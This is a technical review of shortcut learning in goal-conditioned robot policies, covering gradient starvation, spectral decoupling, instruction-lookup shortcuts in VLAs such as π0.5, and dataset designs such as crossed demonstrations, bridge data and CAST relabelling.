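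Starvation can also help the designer. If the goal feature had size 3 and the scene feature size 1, the goal would supply 90% of the margin and the scene weight would stay small.

Researchers don't always separate gradient starvation from simplicity bias. Pezeshki and colleagues list simplicity bias among several names for the same phenomenon. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two. It argues that simplicity bias describes only early training, so it can't explain why a network doesn't learn a more predictive feature later.

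### Adding crossed cases

Suppose a few training examples are crossed and the correct answer always follows the goal. If G is the goal's contribution and S the scene's, the margin is G + S for the usual pairing and G − S for a crossed one. Relying on the scene now helps the usual examples and harms the crossed ones.

Among weights of a given overall size, the maximum-margin solution makes the smallest margin in the data as large as possible. Here it puts zero weight on the scene, even if the data contain only one crossed case. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that a linear model trained by gradient descent on log loss approaches this solution whenever some linear rule classifies every example correctly, so in principle training removes the shortcut.

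The approach is extremely slow, however. After t training steps, the distance from the maximum-margin direction typically shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t. In the two-feature model, if a share d of examples is crossed, the scene's contribution eventually settles at

S = ½ ln((1 − d)/d),

where the usual and crossed examples push the scene weight equally hard in opposite directions. The goal's contribution keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the amount of training. The table measures that amount as the learning rate times the number of steps. On this scale, the model without crossed cases took 15 units to reach a margin of 5.

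| Crossed examples | Scene's eventual contribution | Training until the model gets crossed cases right | Training until the scene supplies 10% of the usual margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | None after the first step | None after the first step |
| 10% | 1.1 | 9 | 33,000 |
| 2% | 1.9 | 70 | 140 million |
| 0% | Grows without limit | Never | Never |

The model starts to get crossed cases right fairly soon, but the scene still strongly influences its decisions for much longer. A somewhat stronger scene cue or a weaker goal signal at test time could therefore still make the model follow the scene instead of the goal.

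In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) analysed the same kind of model. When they trained it, the misleading feature's share of the weights seemed to level off well above zero, and it was higher when crossed cases were rarer.

They found a related effect in neural networks. They built a dataset in which every image appeared once with the usual cue and once with a crossed one, then duplicated the usual pairings until these outnumbered the crossed ones by ten to one. The copies contained no new information, but the networks trained on them relied more on the cue. Recording the usual task over and over could likewise dilute the crossed demonstrations in a robot's training data, though experiments on robots would have to determine how many it needs.

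### Why real observations are harder

The maximum-margin result is reassuring partly because the model has no other inputs. A camera image contains thousands of irrelevant details that a network can use to memorise exceptions. For example, a crease in a tablecloth might be enough to identify one crossed demonstration.

Nagarajan and colleagues explain why this can make even the maximum-margin solution rely on the shortcut. In real image data, fitting more examples correctly takes larger weights. A classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the shortcut for most examples and fitting the few exceptions separately, instead of using the reliable feature for all of them.

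Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs. One input always gave the right answer, another was ten times larger but right only 90% of the time, and the other 298 were random noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but it had used the noise to memorise the ones where the large input was wrong. On new data, it was right about 90% of the time when the large input was right and about 30% of the time when the large input was wrong. The researchers prove that under similar conditions the maximum-margin solution itself depends more on the shortcut (here, the large input) than on the reliable input, so more training wouldn't fix this.

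The choice of optimiser and loss also matters. As in the regression example, Adam would lower the scene's share from 90% to 75%. At a margin of 5, the policy would then follow the goal in a crossed case with probability 0.08, which is better but still poor. Soudry and colleagues warn that Adam can also change the solution that training approaches, although Puli and colleagues cite later proofs that Adam also tends towards large margins.

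Many VLAs minimise something close to squared error instead of log loss. In a linear model with squared error, learning proceeds independently along separate directions, and Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that squared error causes less starvation. But when the scene and goal are completely redundant, there is only one direction to learn. In the regression example, the goal weight stopped at 0.1 because the scene and goal together had already reduced the error to zero.

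Deep networks may also settle early on how they combine their inputs. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) studied pairs of similar inputs, such as the two images from a stereo camera, so that neither would be more informative. It concludes that the first phase of training largely determines how a deep network combines them, and that results from wide, shallow networks don't apply to deep ones. If so, we can't infer much about a VLA from the solution the two-feature model eventually reaches, even if the VLA is trained for a very long time.

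### Spectral decoupling

Pezeshki and colleagues' remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's output before it becomes a probability:

log loss + (λ/2) · output².

A network can reduce its loss on an example by becoming more confident in a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. The penalty discourages the first option, because extra confidence in a familiar feature increases the outputs for every other example that contains it.

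In the two-feature model with complete redundancy, this penalty leaves the scene's share of the margin at 90%. The penalty depends only on the output, so it pushes the two weights in the same 3:1 ratio as before. The model just becomes less confident.

The penalty is much more useful when the training data includes crossed cases. The penalised loss is lowest at one margin, and the model can reach that margin on both crossed and uncrossed examples only if the scene contributes nothing. Training is still slower when there are fewer crossed cases, but it is no longer limited by a contribution that grows only logarithmically.

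Spectral decoupling may help nonlinear networks even without crossed cases. In the experiment with points on a plane, it produced a curved boundary that used both coordinates, although a straight line was enough to separate the groups. But a network that uses both cues could still follow either one when they conflict.

One of Pezeshki and colleagues' main tests used handwritten digits whose color predicted the label in 80% or 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. A network trained the ordinary way scored 23.7% on the test images. One trained with spectral decoupling scored 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained without color. The network trained with spectral decoupling still used color. When the images contained only color, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network, but it was much less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh the color when both were present.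 The researchers chose the training settings using the test data, and they caution that the result mainly shows how much control the method can provide.

Their other main test was identifying blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. They tuned this version's four settings to improve the worst group's accuracy.

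### Later tests of the remedy

Puli and colleagues tested spectral decoupling on three standard datasets, with two training runs for each result. The scores are for the worst-performing group:

| Task | Misleading cue | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond or not | Gender | 72.8% | 81.4% |
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 70.8% | 80.5% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mentions of demographic groups | 60.1% | 69.9% |

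Spectral decoupling helped on all three, but ordinary training did far better on hair color than the 40.4% that Pezeshki and colleagues had reported. Puli and colleagues found that adjusting only the learning rate and weight decay could change ordinary training's score by more than 20 points. Much of the original gain may therefore come from a weak baseline.

They also dispute why spectral decoupling works. They argue that it encourages similar margins on all examples, which is hard to achieve with a shortcut that is right for most examples and wrong for the rest. Spectral decoupling also works in their linear example, where an assumption of the starvation theory fails. Its success is therefore only weak evidence that starvation caused the original problem.

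*Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021) concludes that spectral decoupling did not prevent shortcut learning in detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Most of the negative examples in the combined dataset came from one medical centre. The paper attributes the method's benefits elsewhere to greater robustness when the data change.

These datasets are also easier than a robot dataset with complete redundancy, because they include some examples that break the usual pairing. The penalty would also need adapting for many VLAs. A classifier's output can grow without limit as it becomes more confident, but a policy that predicts movements outputs the movement itself, so penalising the output's size would mainly make the robot move less.

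### Evidence from networks with several kinds of input

Multimodal networks, which combine inputs such as images and sound, more closely resemble a policy that takes images and instructions. *PMR* (2022) found that sound dominated the gradient updates on CREMA-D, an audiovisual dataset, and severely suppressed visual learning. But strengthening the visual gradient improved accuracy only a little. *PMR* suggests that small gradients were only part of the problem, because the updates also pointed in the wrong direction.

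*Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026) measured the imbalance by using Fisher information to track learning from color and depth images. Fisher information reflects how sensitive a network's predictions are to its weights. In all three models the paper examined, one kind of image suppressed learning from the other, even though the suppressed kind worked well alone. Slowing learning from the dominant kind early in training improved results when the two were combined.

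*Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) applies the term gradient starvation to networks that combine text and images. It derives an upper bound on the gradient reaching the weaker input's encoder, which shrinks as the error of the combined prediction falls. Giving each input its own training loss counteracted the effect, as one would expect if the shared loss were responsible.

*Boosting Multimodal Learning via Disentangled Gradient Learning* (2025) reports that even the better-performing input does worse in a jointly trained network than when trained alone. The strong input starving the weak one does not explain this, though each input slowing the other's learning could explain part of it. In the two-feature model, the scene contributed 4.5 with the goal feature present and would have contributed 4.9 without it. The paper attributes the effect more to interference from the part of the network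 that combines the inputs.

None of these studies involves a goal input. Xu and colleagues argue that gradient descent favours a vision-only policy in robots, but they don't track the gradient that reaches the language input. There is no known direct measurement of starvation in a goal-conditioned policy.

Researchers could measure this fairly simply by training the same policy on the same demonstrations twice, once with the table color visible and once with every table gray, and recording the gradient on the weights that connect the instruction to the action. If gradient starvation is the cause, this gradient should fade in the run with visible colors before the policy has learned to use the instruction, and it should recover if the researchers turn the tables gray partway through that run. If it doesn't recover, the policy's failure to learn the instruction would need another explanation,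 such as effects of early training that later data can't easily undo.

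## When the instruction becomes the shortcut

In the examples so far, the scene predicted the goal, so a policy could ignore its goal input. An instruction can also let a policy ignore where objects are in the image. If the ketchup stood in the same place in every demonstration, the policy can use the word "ketchup" alone to decide where to reach, without finding the ketchup in the image. Such a policy does respond to its instruction, because asking for the butter sends the arm somewhere else. But if someone has moved the butter, the arm still goes to where the butter was in the demonstrations.

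### Looking up a place by name

In the reverse shortcut, the policy learns to take the target's location from the goal input instead of the observation. Let p be the position of the requested object. When objects barely move between demonstrations, H(p|g) is close to 0, and the argument about the white and brown tables applies with the goal and observation swapped. A policy that finds the named object in the image and one that has memorized a position for each name make the same movements in every demonstration, so they have the same training loss.

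Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, describe the second policy as a lookup,

π(a|o,g) = π(a|k(g)),

where k(g) is the training instruction most similar to g. This is an idealization, since real policies also use the camera to adjust their movements.

LIBERO's Goal suite has one kind of redundancy without the other. All its tasks share a single scene, so the scene doesn't reveal which task to do. But the objects keep the same places throughout, so the instruction alone is enough to determine where to reach.

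Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, calls the behavior spatial overfitting. Li recombined parts of familiar tasks into 20 new ones. For example, a policy that can put the cream cheese in the bowl and the bowl on the cabinet should be able to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. Four VLAs that did well on the original tasks succeeded in at most 21% of attempts at the new ones, and π0 succeeded in 9%. Blending π0's internal representations of two familiar instructions during the attempt raised its success rate to 83%, so π0 had already learned the necessary movements. Li's evidence that the policies go to a named object's old location is mostly qualitative, but later work has measured the behavior.

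### Moving the object and changing the request

Moving the requested object can't alone distinguish the two shortcuts, because a policy that follows the scene and a policy that looks up the name will both go to the object's old place. Keeping the scene the same and naming another object separates them. The policy that follows the scene still goes to the usual target, while the one that looks up the name goes to where the newly named object stood in the demonstrations that requested it.

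*Seeing Is Not Reaching* reports both tests for six VLAs on five tasks from the Object suite. To move an object, the researchers swapped it with another one in the scene. They recorded where the gripper first closed:

| Policy | Object moved: closed at its old place | Object moved: closed on the object | New request: closed at the usual target's place | New request: closed at the named object's training place |
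|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 100% | 0% | 84% | 15% |
| π0-FAST | 99.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 95.5% |
| π0 | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 98.5% |
| π0.5 | 60.5% | 21% | 18% | 78.5% |

The top three policies rely on the scene, while the three π models rely mostly on the object's name in the instruction. In this suite, the requested object is always in one of two spots, so a policy only has to memorize which spot goes with each name.

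The object's name clearly affects where π0.5's gripper first closes, although Grant and colleagues found no significant effect on where the arm finished. But after a new request, the gripper closed on the named object in only 2 of 200 episodes.

Chen and colleagues looked at a wider range of failures. They changed instructions or layouts in 381 attempts by π0.5 and labeled what the robot did. It repeated the original task in 52% of attempts and did another trained task in 15%. Only 4% were incoherent. For instance, it could smoothly put the bowl on the cabinet when asked to put a plate there instead.

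The policy still responded to the scene rather than replaying a recording. When the researchers swapped two objects and shifted them slightly, the arm adjusted to the shifted position of the wrong object in all nine attempts. The instruction seems to determine roughly where the arm goes, and the camera guides it once it is close.

### Two routes from the instruction to the action

A policy that goes to the old place may have lost the ability to locate the named object, or it may still be able to locate the object but not move to it. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* examines this through attention, the mechanism by which one part of the network draws information from another. When the researchers moved a wine bottle, the share of attention from the words "wine bottle" to its new place rose from 0% to 30% in π0.5. The vision-language model underlying π0.5 showed a similar shift. π0 and π0-FAST showed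 no such shift and had already lost the ability to locate the named object before their training on LIBERO.

Attention alone doesn't show what guides the arm, so the researchers blocked parts of it. In π0.5, the instruction can reach the part that produces actions by two routes. On the image route, the network combines the instruction with the image features, and the action part reads the result. On the direct route, the action part reads the instruction itself. The table shows what happened in 200 episodes with a moved object:

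| Route blocked | Closed on the moved object | Closed at its old place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Image route | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct route | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The first column excludes two tasks in which the swap put the object where another task's target usually stands, because the policy might go there from memory. Completed tasks can therefore outnumber reaches.

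Blocking the image route eliminated the correct reaches, while blocking the direct route more than doubled them. π0.5 therefore uses its ability to find the named object, but the direct route often overrides it. In the original scenes, 199 of 200 reaches were still correct after the direct route was blocked, because both routes lead to the object when it is in its usual place.

The direct route can't fully explain why the gripper closes at the old place. It still closed there in 86 episodes with both routes blocked, when no information from the instruction could reach the action. The rest of the scene must account for some of this tendency, so the two shortcuts can work together in one policy.

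Another test gave the action part a different object's instruction while the image features still received the original one. In the orange juice task, the gripper went to the other object's training position in 16 of 50 episodes after this swap, and in none with the original instruction. The swap had no such effect in the alphabet soup task, so the strength of the shortcut seems to vary between objects.

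### Guidance that separates the routes

The researchers turned these blocks into a correction called Pathway-Separated Guidance. π0.5 produces a movement by starting with random numbers and adjusting them in ten steps. Let v be the adjustment it predicts at a given step. Predicting it again with each route blocked gives the contribution of that route:

v_image = v − v(image route blocked)

v_direct = v − v(direct route blocked).

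The policy then uses

v + 5v_image − v_direct.

For v_image, the block covers only the object names and the main camera. The method needs no retraining and no information about where the object is, but each query takes about 50% longer.

| Test | π0.5 | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Object suite, objects moved: first closed on the requested object | 22.0% | 52.6% |
| Object suite, objects moved: completed the task | 16.6% | 40.8% |
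| Three suites, objects moved: completed the task | 31.7% | 44.7% |
| Three suites, changed request: completed the task | 29.6% | 34.3% |
| Original tasks: completed the task | 96.7% | 95.2% |

The researchers chose the multiplier of 5 using some of the test tasks. Correct reaches still rose from 18.2% to 42.5% on Object suite episodes whose tasks and starting states both differed from those used to choose it.

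The gains depend on what the policy can already do. With the milk moved, correct reaches rose from 0 to 46 out of 50. With the barbecue sauce moved, they stayed at 0, and π0.5's attention had not singled out the sauce by name. The method produced only 6 correct reaches in 500 episodes on π0, and no completed tasks.

An earlier method, CAG, compares predictions with and without the entire instruction and amplifies the difference, which strengthens both routes. With the alphabet soup moved, CAG reduced π0.5's correct reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50, and the gripper mostly closed on the butter standing in the soup's old place. Making a policy depend more on its instruction can therefore make it worse at carrying out that instruction.

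### Inserting one task's activations into another

Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activations while it successfully performed one task. Then they gave it a different scene and instruction, and at every step replaced the activations in the last two layers of its action part with the recorded ones. They reasoned that the robot should look for the cup in the new scene if those activations represented something like "pick up the cup", but repeat the old path if they represented a path.

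In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the policy's movements were closer in direction to the recorded task than to the task it had been given. By a stricter comparison of the shape of the whole path, the same was true in 87% of 338 episodes. Random activations of the same size gave about 46%, roughly chance, so the effect came from the content of the recording. The effect was much weaker in SmolVLA (52%) and GR00T N1.5 (57%).

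They repeated the experiment on a physical arm with a version of π0.5 trained on seven tabletop tasks. The inserted activations made the arm attempt the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. They then moved the target object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position, where it closed on empty air or picked up the wrong block. Without the inserted activations, the policy reached the moved object.

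Grant and colleagues conclude that π0.5 relies on movement programs tied to fixed coordinates, and that this explains why VLAs fail when objects move. I don't think the injection results support the second conclusion.

The overwritten layers are the last ones before the output, so the camera image can't change the movement. The paper's appendix reports that when the network also starts from the recorded random numbers, as it did on the physical arm, it outputs exactly the recorded action. The 50 trials were therefore close to playing back a recording. Even a policy that found objects perfectly would have gone to the old position, because its last layers also have to specify one particular movement.

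The contrast with the untouched policy shows that the network has selected a specific movement by those last layers and that the live image normally influences which one, but it doesn't show that the policy normally works from fixed coordinates.

Chen and colleagues provide evidence from conditions closer to normal operation. They took 45 attempts in which π0.5 performed a task it had been trained on instead of the one requested. Keeping the image fixed, they compared the network's internal state under the requested instruction with its state under each of ten training instructions. In 34 attempts, the closest state came from the instruction for the task the robot had performed. Matching the instructions by wording alone picked out that task in 22. This suggests that an unfamiliar instruction often puts the network in nearly the same state as a familiar one.

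### How far the object has moved

The untouched arm's success with the moved object doesn't rule out the reverse shortcut either, because 10 to 15 cm may be too short a distance to reveal it. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* moved objects by different amounts in simulation and counted π0.5's correct reaches:

| Distance moved | Goal suite | Object suite |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 cm | 100% | 90% |
| 20 to 30 cm | 55% | 11% |
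| Over 30 cm | 24% | 0% |

Even π0-FAST, which almost always goes to the named object's old location, reached 80% of the Goal objects moved by less than 20 cm, but only 3% of those moved by more than 30 cm. A policy can go to the usual area, see the object nearby and correct its path. This explanation fits π0.5 too, whose action part attends less to the object as the gripper gets further away.

The physical robot had different training data, so its range may differ. A more informative test would leave the network unchanged and swap the target with another object at least 30 cm away.

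### Why positions have to vary too

If a policy's behavior changes when the instruction changes, the policy uses its goal input, but it may not use the instruction to find the object. In the Goal suite, a policy that stored one path per instruction would have an I(a;g|o) of 3.3 bits when tested with all ten instructions, the same as a policy that found each object by sight. To tell the two apart, a tester also has to keep the instruction fixed, move the object well away from its usual place, and check that the arm reaches for it there.

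The same applies to training data. Pairing each scene with several tasks makes the instruction necessary, but the policy can still get the location from the name unless the objects move:

| Demonstrations | Does the scene give away the task? | Does the instruction give away the place? |
|---|---|---|
| One task per scene, fixed positions | Yes | Yes |
| Many tasks in one fixed layout | No | Yes |
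| Many layouts, one task in each, target's place varies | Yes | No |
| Many layouts, many tasks in each | No | No |

More demonstrations of the same kind don't help. When Chen and colleagues increased the training data from 25% to 100% of the original demonstrations, success with swapped objects or changed tasks stayed at least 34 points below success on the familiar tasks. On a physical arm, they kept the number of demonstrations at 400 but used ones in which the same instruction called for different movements, and they also changed the training procedure. Success at new positions rose from 3 to 35 out of 40.

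The layouts also have to look different enough for the policy to tell which movement each one requires. In an early attempt, Chen and colleagues mirrored the Object scenes from front to back. This changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, and success on the *original* tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring from left to right, or adding a shift, made the layouts easier to tell apart and restored performance.

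A few alternative places per object may not be enough, since three training regions per object were too few in the experiment by Emukpere and colleagues.

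## Designing data so that the goal input is needed

A collector can make the goal input necessary by recording the same observation with different goals and different correct actions. If one demonstration at a white table moves the cube left for "place left" and another at the same table moves it right for "place right", no function of the observation alone can reproduce both.

A policy learns to use its goal input only if the data pairs the same observation with different goals that require different actions. If two goals require the same action, as paraphrases do, the policy learns nothing from the difference between them. Different actions in visibly different scenes don't help either, because the policy can choose the action from the scene alone. In practice, "the same observation" means that nothing visible depends on which task the collector chose, so recording one task at a time can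 violate the condition even at a single table.

Each instruction also needs to appear in clearly different scenes that call for different actions, as Chen and colleagues recommend, so that the policy doesn't learn a single fixed movement for each instruction.

### Balanced questions about pictures

Researchers in visual question answering faced a similar problem a decade ago. Their networks were meant to answer questions about photographs, but often did fairly well without them. In the standard dataset, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is".

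In *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016), Yash Goyal, Tejas Khot and colleagues balanced the dataset by showing people 24 photographs similar to the original for each question and asking them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Each balanced question then had two similar pictures with different answers, so a model could not get both right from the question alone.

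One of the best networks of the time scored about 60% on the old test and 54% on the balanced one. Training it on the same amount of balanced data raised its score on the balanced test to 56%, and training it on about twice as much raised that score to 59%, so more of the gain came from the extra data than from the balancing.

### What each design breaks

Robot data is harder to balance, because each new pairing needs a demonstration as well as a picture. Collectors have several options:

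| Design | What they add | What it breaks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full crossing | Every feasible task in every scene | Any rule that takes the task from the scene | Many pairings, with few demonstrations of each |
| Partial crossing | Several tasks per scene, in overlapping groups | "This scene means this task" | Some pairings remain untaught |
| Bridge data | One extra task, recorded in every scene | The same rule, but less directly | The original tasks stay in their own scenes |
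| Distractor objects | Other objects that are sometimes the target | "Take whatever is on the table" | Demonstrations for those objects too |
| Varied positions | A new arrangement for each demonstration | Looking up a place by name | Resetting the table, and harder learning |
| Edited images | Recorded images with a new viewpoint or object | The link between the task and that feature | Computing time and visual errors |
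| Synthetic labels | New instructions and actions for old images | One task per recorded scene | Wrong labels, and no images of what follows |

A distractor helps only if it is the goal in some demonstrations of the same scene. If a stapler sits beside the cup in every demonstration and is never the goal, the policy can learn to ignore staplers, and H(g|o) remains zero.

The most informative crossed demonstration leaves the scene's usual target in view while the robot fetches something else. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) tested VLAs on instructions that conflicted with the training task for a scene, then removed the objects used in that task. The average language-grounding score rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, so those objects had evidently been causing the policies to revert to the old task.

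### A third object as a bridge

Xing and colleagues tested bridge data on a physical robot arm with two cameras. They recorded 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all from the left camera, and 20 of putting a snack bag there, all from the right. Both bags were on the table every time. After training on these recordings, π0 often chose the bag that had been moved in that camera's demonstrations, even when the instruction named the other one.

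Human raters scored each crossed trial 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for ambiguous behavior and 0 for an attempt at the instructed task, whether or not it succeeded. The researchers then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints:

| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success in crossed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With the third object | 0 | 0.75 |
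| With synthetic viewpoints instead | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Each crossed case had ten trials, so the success rates correspond to about 4, 15 and 11 successes out of 20. The improvement from the third object is too large to be due to chance, but it is much less certain that the third object is better than synthetic viewpoints.

The success of the bridge is a little surprising, because the added data never show the tissue bag from the right or the snack bag from the left. A policy could still fit all the data by checking whether the instruction named the third object and otherwise using the camera view to choose the task. If all four pairings of camera and task were equally common, the camera would leave 1 bit of uncertainty about the task instead of 0. The policy would then need the instruction to tell whether the task involved the third object, but not to choose between the original two tasks.

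π0 used it for those anyway. Perhaps it was easier to handle all three instructions in the same way than to learn a special rule for one of them. The third object may also have taught the network that the camera's position is irrelevant to where the arm should go. The comparison doesn't include a version with the same number of extra demonstrations but no bridge, so some of the gain could come from having more data.

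### Ten viewpoints can be worse than two

In their LIBERO experiments with two groups of tasks filmed from different camera angles, Xing and colleagues also varied the number of bowl positions and instructions in each group. Increasing this number from one to five reduced shortcuts in π0 and in MiniVLA, a small VLA, but didn't help Diffusion Policy, which receives no language. The shortcut score usually fell before the success rate rose, so a policy could stop relying on the camera angle well before it could do the right task.

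Another experiment added eight viewpoints to these two, for a total of ten, and no two tasks shared a viewpoint. MiniVLA's success in crossed cases dropped to zero, even though the researchers tested the same bowl positions and viewpoints as before.

The entropy of the task given the viewpoint explains why more variety could do harm here. Knowing the viewpoint leaves log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, of uncertainty about the task when each viewpoint has five equally common tasks, but none when each has only one. The bowl's position identified the task in both datasets, but in the ten-viewpoint version the camera angle alone was also enough to identify it.

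More viewpoints help only if they are independent of the task, which Xing and colleagues assume in their mathematical propositions. That condition is easy to break by accident, for example by moving the camera whenever a new task begins.

### Editing images that already exist

Xing and colleagues created the synthetic viewpoints with ZeroNVS, a model that generates a view of a scene from another angle, given one image. They converted each left-camera image into a right-camera one and vice versa. The recorded action stays correct because the arm should make the same movement wherever the camera is. Unlike the bridge, this method supplies the missing pairings directly. Flaws in the generated images could explain why the method didn't remove the shortcut completely.

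Changing the object takes more work. In another real-robot dataset, the banana was always filmed from the left camera on a yellow tablecloth, and the watermelon from the right camera without the tablecloth. Software cut the banana out of each image, filled in the background and pasted a watermelon in the same place. It then put the banana back elsewhere as a distractor. The arm's recorded path now led to the watermelon, so the demonstration could be used with the watermelon instruction.

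This editing reduced the real-robot shortcut score from 0.8 to about 0.25. The result is weaker evidence that the robot could do the task, because the researchers used a simplified version of the editing and measured shortcuts rather than success. A watermelon pasted in place of a banana is in the right position, but a grip meant for a banana may not be able to lift it. Editing works best when the change shouldn't affect the movement, as with a different camera angle or tablecloth.

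### CAST: new instructions for old recordings

CAST, the method by Glossop and colleagues, keeps the images and adds other things the robot could have done. For recorded journeys by wheeled robots, it works as follows:

1. Software cuts each journey into segments where the robot's heading changes sharply. It labels each segment with one of six short commands: turn left, turn right, adjust left, adjust right, go forward or stop. The boundaries serve as decision points.
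2. A small policy learns to turn an image and a short command into the next eight movements. The labels come directly from the robot's movements, so this policy has good reason to use them.
3. At each decision point, a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the image and a description of what the robot did. It proposes other instructions that would have been possible there, each with a matching short command.
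4. The small policy produces eight movements for each proposed command. The image, the new instruction and these movements become a new training example.

The same image then appears with two or more goals and different actions.

The original recordings had no instructions, so Gemini also wrote some for the journeys the robots had actually made. After filtering, the dataset contained about 16,000 journeys, 65,000 of these instructions and 86,000 synthetic actions.

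The method's information bound uses the short command, which we can call c. Since c can be computed from the action, it can't contain more information about the instruction than the action does. Therefore

I(a;g|o) ≥ I(c;g|o) = H(c|o) − H(c|g,o).

The right-hand side is larger when the data pairs each image with many different commands and each instruction makes its command easy to predict. If four commands are equally common at an image and the instruction always determines which one applies, the goal provides at least 2 bits of information at that image.

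Wrong labels lower this value but needn't reduce it to zero. If 30% of the instructions were paired with one of the other three commands, chosen at random, H(c|g,o) would rise to about 1.36 bits, and the bound would still be 0.64 bits. This may help explain why CAST tolerates rather poor labels. Eleven people judged 440 sampled labels and considered only about 60% of the descriptions of real journeys and 70% of the new instructions correct. The labels usually went wrong in how they related the movement to the scene, and some of the new movements would probably have led to a collision.

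To see what the new instructions added, Glossop and colleagues trained two otherwise identical VLAs, one with those instructions and one with only the descriptions of real journeys. They report a 27% improvement on 27 navigation tasks with five trials each. Their task-by-task counts give a larger gap, with 68 successes out of 135 for the CAST version and 23 for the standard one. But the standard VLA did better when told to move to the left or right of a pillar, succeeding in all ten trials while the CAST version succeeded in two.

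They also applied CAST to a robot arm, using 60,000 recordings to generate about 500,000 new instructions with actions. The result depended on whether other objects were on the table:

| Six tasks, ten trials each | Standard VLA | With CAST |
|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 32 of 60 | 35 of 60 |
| Distractors present | 19 of 60 | 32 of 60 |

Glossop and colleagues describe the second result as a doubling. Their printed total for CAST is 35, but the results for the individual tasks add up to 32, which makes the improvement about 1.7-fold. The difference was small without distractors, when the scene gave away the task. We would expect this if CAST mainly improved the use of instructions.

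With distractors present, the standard VLA put the mushroom on the plate in eight of ten trials when asked, but never put it in the pot or on the cloth when asked to do so. The policy may have defaulted to the plate, although Glossop and colleagues report that it often wavered between options.

An advantage of CAST over recording more tasks from the start is that its new actions can begin partway through an attempt, when the robot's position would otherwise reveal the goal. However, CAST has no images of what the robot would see after leaving the recorded route. When a person walked in front of the robot, success fell from 63% to between 37% and 43%, often because the robot didn't return to its task. Possible reasons include the missing images and how slowly the policy ran.

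### How many crossed cases are enough?

The best-known measurement comes from an agent without a goal input. In CoinRun, a video game, the agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that agents trained with the coin always at the right end learned to run there. When the coin was elsewhere, they usually ran past it.

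The researchers then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the levels. Random placement in 2% of levels greatly reduced the number of missed coins, and higher shares reduced it further.

How far the crossed cases depart from the usual pattern also matters. In a maze game from the same paper, a mouse had to find cheese that was at first always in the top right corner. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner and gradually enlarged the region. The mouse kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, perhaps because the corner was still close to the cheese.

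Less spread was enough in CoinRun, where *Goal Misgeneralization* found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level could find coins anywhere. The shortcut may have lost the agent more reward there than in the maze, because an agent that runs past a coin, even a nearby one, gets nothing until it turns back.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing the wrong goal can lose reward, and scale the total reward in each level to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal then loses at most α on average. If training stops within ε of the best possible average reward, and α is no larger than ε, training can end with such a policy. For example, if α is 0.02 and ε is 0.03, the policy can't be ruled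 out by its average reward.

The theorem says only that this outcome is possible. The CoinRun agents mostly learned to pursue the coin at 2%, so it isn't inevitable.

A small share of crossed cases can also have a large effect on a goal-conditioned policy, provided that the shortcut is heavily penalized in them, but the 2% figure doesn't carry over. An agent that misses the coin loses the entire reward for that level, whereas an imitating robot that ignores its instruction may have a higher loss at only one decision point in a long demonstration. The game can also generate new levels indefinitely, while 2% of 400 demonstrations is eight, few enough for a network to memorize. And the agent could see the coin, so it didn't have to learn to connect a sentence to a movement.

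No one seems to have measured a comparable curve for robots that follow instructions. The obvious way to do so with the white and brown tables would be to train the same policy with 0, 8, 40 and 200 crossed demonstrations out of 400. Until someone does this, an even mix is the safest choice for new data, and a small share of crossed demonstrations is still worth adding to an old dataset.

### Covering only some of the pairings

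With N features that each take k values, full crossing requires data for all kᴺ combinations, but covering each value at least once takes a number of changes proportional only to kN. *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) studies whether a robot can then handle the combinations it hasn't seen.

Features can be varied in several patterns during data collection. "Diagonal" changes every feature at once, so no value repeats. "L" changes one feature at a time and returns to the same base setting after each change. "Stair" also changes one feature at a time but keeps the earlier changes. In simulations with two features of ten values each, all three came close to full coverage after 20 changes instead of 100. With five features, only Stair clearly beat random combinations.

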